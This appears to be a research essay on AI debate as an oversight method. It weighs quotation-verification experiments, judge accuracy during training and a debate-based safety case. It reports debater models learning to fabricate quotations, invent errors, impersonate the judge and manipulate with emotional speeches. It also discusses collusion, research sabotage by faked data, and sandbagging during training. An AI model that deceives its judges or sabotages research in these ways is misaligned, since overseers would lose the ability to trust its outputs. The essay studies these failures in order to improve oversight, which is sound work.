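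It may seem odd that the solutions kept improving while the judge got worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of solutions are correct and that the critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is

0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.42, or 42%.

This is worse than tossing a coin, but training still favours correct solutions because they are three times as likely as wrong ones to earn a reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' score difference is meant to measure this advantage, whereas the quotation experiments mostly report accuracy.

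Kenton and colleagues, whose judge held up better, suggest that the other group chose problems that were too easy for its model and then had to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning. The word limits on Bob may also explain part of the difference.

### What a certified source would have prevented

The training runs with and without a hidden text led to several kinds of failure, and certified quotations would have stopped few of them.

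| What the model learned to do | Where it happened | Would certified quotations have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make up quotations | Mathematics, weakened judge | Yes, if the judge heeded the labels |
| Claim that Alice had misread the problem | Mathematics, weakened judge | Partly, since the judge would still have to compare the wording |
| Invent arithmetic errors | Mathematics, weakened judge, Bob told to mislead | No, but a calculator might |
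| Pose as the judge or the opponent | Mathematics, solution only | No |
| Use long, emphatic or emotional critiques | Mathematics, both groups | No |
| Agree first and attack in the last speech | Mathematics, second group | No, but a different order of speeches might |
| Repeat the same quotations | Hidden story, consultants | No, it happened despite the check |

Verifying quotations would also not help if the debaters cooperated to fool the judge, for example by both leaving out the decisive passage. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate depends on both sides trying to win and hope to train models before they are misaligned enough to collude.

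Arnesen and colleagues' results don't show that hidden stories made training safe. Their debaters were small and went through only two rounds of self-play training, while Kenton and colleagues trained a far more capable model for many steps. Longer training on stories might also have produced emotional speeches or some new way to misuse genuine quotations. The mathematics experiments show that an opponent can improve training without any certified source, but the improvement depended on word limits in one group of experiments and came with a badly misled judge in the other.

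None of these groups trained the same debaters with and without verified quotations. Arnesen and colleagues' set-up would suit that comparison, since their code is public and the labels on quotations are easy to remove. If forged quotations then spread during training and the judge's accuracy fell, the critics would have direct evidence that the earlier gains depended on the check. If accuracy rose by about the same four points, most of the gain would be coming from the opponent.

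## What would have to hold for quotation results to carry over?

Training the same debaters with and without certified quotations would test one condition for results to carry over to other settings. At least six other conditions matter, and experimenters could test most of them one at a time. That would be more useful than arguing about whether stories resemble research.

### Whether the honest debater has something to show

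Quotation experiments rely on a few short passages being enough to settle the question. This fails when the evidence is spread thinly across many sources. If forty trials of a drug each shift the odds a little, a debater with a few hundred words can't present all forty. To measure this, an experimenter could ask someone who knows the answer to pick the most helpful 250 words of genuine extracts, and have judges answer from those alone. If judges needed 5,000 words of extracts to do as well as they do with 250 words of a story, the evidence wouldn't fit in a debate of the usual length.

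A debater must also lose more than it gains by forging evidence. String matching ensures this for quotations if the judge heeds the labels. But in research, the AI system under supervision may produce the evidence itself. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might fake its experimental data. A quotation from the agent's log could then pass any quotation check even though the log was false.

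Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dishonest debater wins 30% of debates without forging evidence, 90% when a forgery passes the check, and none when the check exposes it. Forging then raises the debater's win rate if more than a third of forgeries pass, so the check must catch at least two thirds of them to remove that advantage. Experimenters could estimate the real pass rate by paying people, or training models, to plant false evidence and recording how much of it passes.

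The honest debater also has to find the evidence. It can search all of a short story, but the choice of quotations was still the main weakness in Khan and colleagues' debates. In a separate trial, human judges did noticeably worse when weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, wrote the debates. An experimenter could place a known decisive passage in increasingly large collections, from a single story to ten thousand reports, and count how often the honest debater quotes it. This test would not cover obfuscated arguments, because nobody knows where their flaws are.

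### Whether the judge can use it

The stories are in plain English, so a judge can usually see what a quoted sentence implies, but she may not be able to tell what a table of statistics implies, even if software has verified every figure. The simplest test is to show judges the decisive item, labelled as genuine and without any arguments, and compare their conclusions with those of experts.

The detective-story experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests another test, since its prompts vary the style of a speech while keeping the evidence, citations and conclusion fixed. If a judge's verdicts change with the style, she is responding to something other than the evidence. For debates with no hidden information, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends auditing before deployment whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge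 and whether the judge verifies what the critic says.

A judge who understands the evidence will still go wrong if most of it supports the false answer. In the simple model of quotation checks, certification helps only when true answers have more quotable support. Experimenters could test for this by collecting the best genuine quotations for each answer and letting judges choose without hearing arguments. They should use unfiltered questions, because the usual filters remove those on which readers of the text disagree. The score difference that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed would then measure how much a whole debate adds to or subtracts from the true answer's advantage.

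Khan's results conflict on whether longer debates increase that advantage. The model that selected the speeches rated the right side's drafts higher and the wrong side's lower over successive rounds. Yet the judge was most accurate after one or two rounds.

### Whether it lasts, and whether the graded questions are typical

Most quotation experiments report how accurate the judge is before any training. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that how fast the judge gets worse may matter more than its initial accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that one judge starts at 88% and loses two points every hundred training steps, while another starts at 76% and loses half a point. After 800 steps both are at 72%, and from then on the second judge is more accurate. An experiment on transfer should therefore report the judge's accuracy throughout training.

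The last condition is that questions with an answer key resemble questions without one. Nobody can test this directly, but experimenters could sort questions that have a key by how much experts agree on the answer, then see whether debate helps less as agreement falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that debate raises accuracy by 25 points where all experts agree, 15 where most agree and 5 where they are nearly split. That decline would not be enough to conclude that debate does nothing for open questions.

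But the key itself is less reliable where experts disagree. If it is wrong on a share *e* of questions, and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's, a judge whose true accuracy is *a* will appear to have an accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

The measured gain is therefore the gain in *a* multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. A true gain of 25 points would appear as 15 if the key were wrong 20% of the time, and as 5 if it were wrong 40% of the time. Errors in the key could therefore explain the whole decline. Experimenters would need an independent estimate of how often the key is wrong, for instance from questions that later events or new measurements settled.

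### Separating evidence from judgement

A debate can help a judge by giving her evidence she lacks or by improving her judgement of evidence she already has. An experiment could separate these two effects by varying whether the judge can read the text and whether software verifies the quotations, and by including judges who hear no debate. When the quotations are not verified, the debaters and the judge must know that no software will reveal a fake one.

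All the accuracies in this table are invented.

| | No debate | Debate, uncertified quotations | Debate, certified quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text hidden | 50% | 62% | 76% |
| Text visible | 88% | 89% | 89% |

When the judge can't read the text, debate with certified quotations raises her accuracy by 26 points, 12 from argument and 14 from the certificate. Once she can read it, debate adds one point, and the certificate adds nothing because she can look up the quotations herself. This suggests that debate gives the judge evidence but hardly improves her judgement.

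The 12 points for argument include whatever the judge learns about the story from debaters she has no special reason to trust, so they don't measure reasoning alone. The split also depends on the order in which we add the parts. Suppose another group of judges saw both sides' certified quotations without arguments, and 80% were right. Adding arguments would then have lowered accuracy by four points. Khan and colleagues found a loss of this kind with a model judge, which was much more accurate when debaters could only quote.

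Khan's experiments cover three of these six conditions: certified debate with the story hidden, and no debate with the story either hidden or visible. The human figure with the story visible, about 89%, comes from the people who originally tested the questions, and Khan's team expected readers to do better on its stricter selection of questions. The experiments don't cover debates in which debaters know they can forge quotations or debates with the story visible, and the critics' objection depends on those conditions.

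Different patterns of results would support different predictions. In these invented examples, unaided judges are right 50% of the time when the text is hidden and only 65% of the time when they can read it, because the questions are harder than in the first table.

| Hidden, uncertified | Hidden, certified | Visible, with debate | What to expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 66% | Gains only where some check is as reliable as the certificate |
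| 62% | 76% | 66% | Smaller gains without such a check, and little help with a capability gap |
| 74% | 76% | 66% | Gains without certification, if the judge lacks information and could understand it |
| 62% | 76% | 75% | Some help with a capability gap too, if the judge can follow the arguments |

The harder questions are necessary because accuracy near 90% leaves little room for debate to improve it. On the story questions used by Michael's group, the practical limit was about 92.5%. If the same limit applied in the first table, the one-point gain from debate with the text visible would have closed 22% of the 4.5-point gap. If the limit were 90%, the same gain would have closed half the gap. It is therefore hard to judge how much debate helped without knowing the limit.

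A difference that small is also very hard to detect. An experimenter would need about 16,000 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 89% from 88%. With 400 in each, the margin of error on the difference would be more than four percentage points.

The second experiment by Parrish and colleagues avoids this problem. Judges with the story and extracts were right only about 75% of the time, well below any plausible ceiling, and the arguments still didn't help.

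### What a safety case would need from debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch one that relies on debate. Their imagined system is slightly better than people at AI research. It works for perhaps twelve hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection and returns something like a research paper. The main danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

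Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has made the system good at debate, so that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. When both debaters play this well, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small during use, because debate training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The second claim is closest to the quotation experiments. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that would follow every possible argument and counterargument and ask a human about each. They assume this procedure, which is far too large to carry out, would mostly give correct answers. Debate then has to reach nearly the same answers by following a single line of argument.

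They list several assumptions behind this. Developers need evidence that the models are not holding back in training by avoiding high-reward strategies they don't want reinforced. Debaters must be unable to win with obfuscated arguments. Small errors in the subclaims must not change the conclusion. The human judgements that a model would imitate during training must be mostly right.

We can learn something about human judgements from quotation experiments. In Khan's debates, human judges chose the wrong answer 12% of the time. The judge's own mistakes, such as inattention, faulty logic or a misleading intuition, contributed to at most 36% of those cases, or about 4% of all debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out over training and worry mainly about systematic ones. Khan's team found that combining up to six judgements on the same question raised accuracy from 88%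 to between 95% and 98%, so many of the mistakes were probably not shared by all the judges.

This is encouraging, but stories are a weak test for systematic error. An invented plot gives people few intuitions that could mislead them, and only 5% of the wrong verdicts involved a misleading intuition. Results from factual topics are less reassuring. Of the group procedures Carro and colleagues tried with people, weighted voting worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In panels of identical AI judges, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. This pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

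Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates as evidence that human judgements are good enough, and list three possible weaknesses in this evidence. Nobody knows how low the systematic error has to be. Results on questions with known answers may not generalize to other questions. On questions without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. More debates about stories would not solve any of these problems.

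Quotation experiments provide even less support for the other assumptions. Prompted debaters receive no training, so experiments with them cannot show whether a model would hold back during training. Debates about short stories rarely produce obfuscated arguments. The judge usually reads the whole debate about a story, but in the debates Buhl and colleagues have in mind, she decides only the last small question, after many steps in which errors could build up. They call the practical evidence for debate limited, partly because most experiments use QuALITY and break questions down very little.

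Even excellent judge accuracy could not be used directly in the safety case, which needs the error rate of the system after training. That rate may be higher or lower than the judge's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system takes 1,000 actions in one run and needs 50 bad ones to sabotage the research. With an error rate of 1%, it would take about 10 bad actions, too few to succeed, but with 12% it would take about 120, which is more than enough. The 12% error rate from Khan's debates can't be used in this calculation because it is the judge's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes itself as testing only a narrower prerequisite, whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal. Quotation experiments test much the same thing with the text hidden from the judge.

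Honest answers might not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can be honest and follow the rules yet still disclose information it should not. A quotation check would not catch this, because a leaked passage can be genuine.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques, and they present their sketch mainly to find out which research is missing.

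### Quotation experiments as a minimum test

Quotation experiments might still be an easy way to rule out protocols, even if success with stories proves little about real oversight. Verified quotations make the judge's task easier, so a protocol that fails with them seems unlikely to succeed without them.

How much a failure should count depends on how often good protocols fail the test. Imagine 100 protocols, of which 20 would work in real oversight, and suppose that 48 of the other 80 pass the quotation test. If 18 of the 20 good ones pass, then a protocol that passes has a 27% chance of being good and one that fails has a 6% chance, so failure is strong evidence against a protocol. But if only 12 of the 20 pass, the chance is 20% whether a protocol passes or fails, so the test doesn't help distinguish good protocols from bad ones.

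Good protocols have failed this test before. In a New York University study, debates between copies of GPT-4 did no better than consultancy, probably because of the debaters rather than the protocol. If researchers had required protocols to pass this test, they would have given up on debates between models shortly before Khan and colleagues reported large gains from them.

The number of rounds is a clearer counterexample. When judges could not read the story, Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not help the strongest model judge, and that weaker judges such as GPT-3.5 became less accurate after the second round. By the minimum test, a designer would leave out rebuttals, especially for weak judges. Yet when Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with no certified text, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge and made no difference to the normal one. Training may explain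 part of the contrast, since Khan's debaters were not learning from the verdicts. But real oversight would also involve training, so a designer who relied on the quotation test would have made the wrong choice.

The inference is safer when the debaters, judge and questions stay the same and only the certificate is removed. The dishonest debater then has more ways to lie and the judge has less to rely on, so accuracy should not rise. The misleading fact checks in the debates about imaginary continents showed that this is not guaranteed.

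The minimum test is least useful for tasks where the judge can already see everything. A critic that is good at finding inputs that make a program fail may be bad at choosing quotations from a science-fiction story, but that would be a poor reason not to use it for reviewing code.
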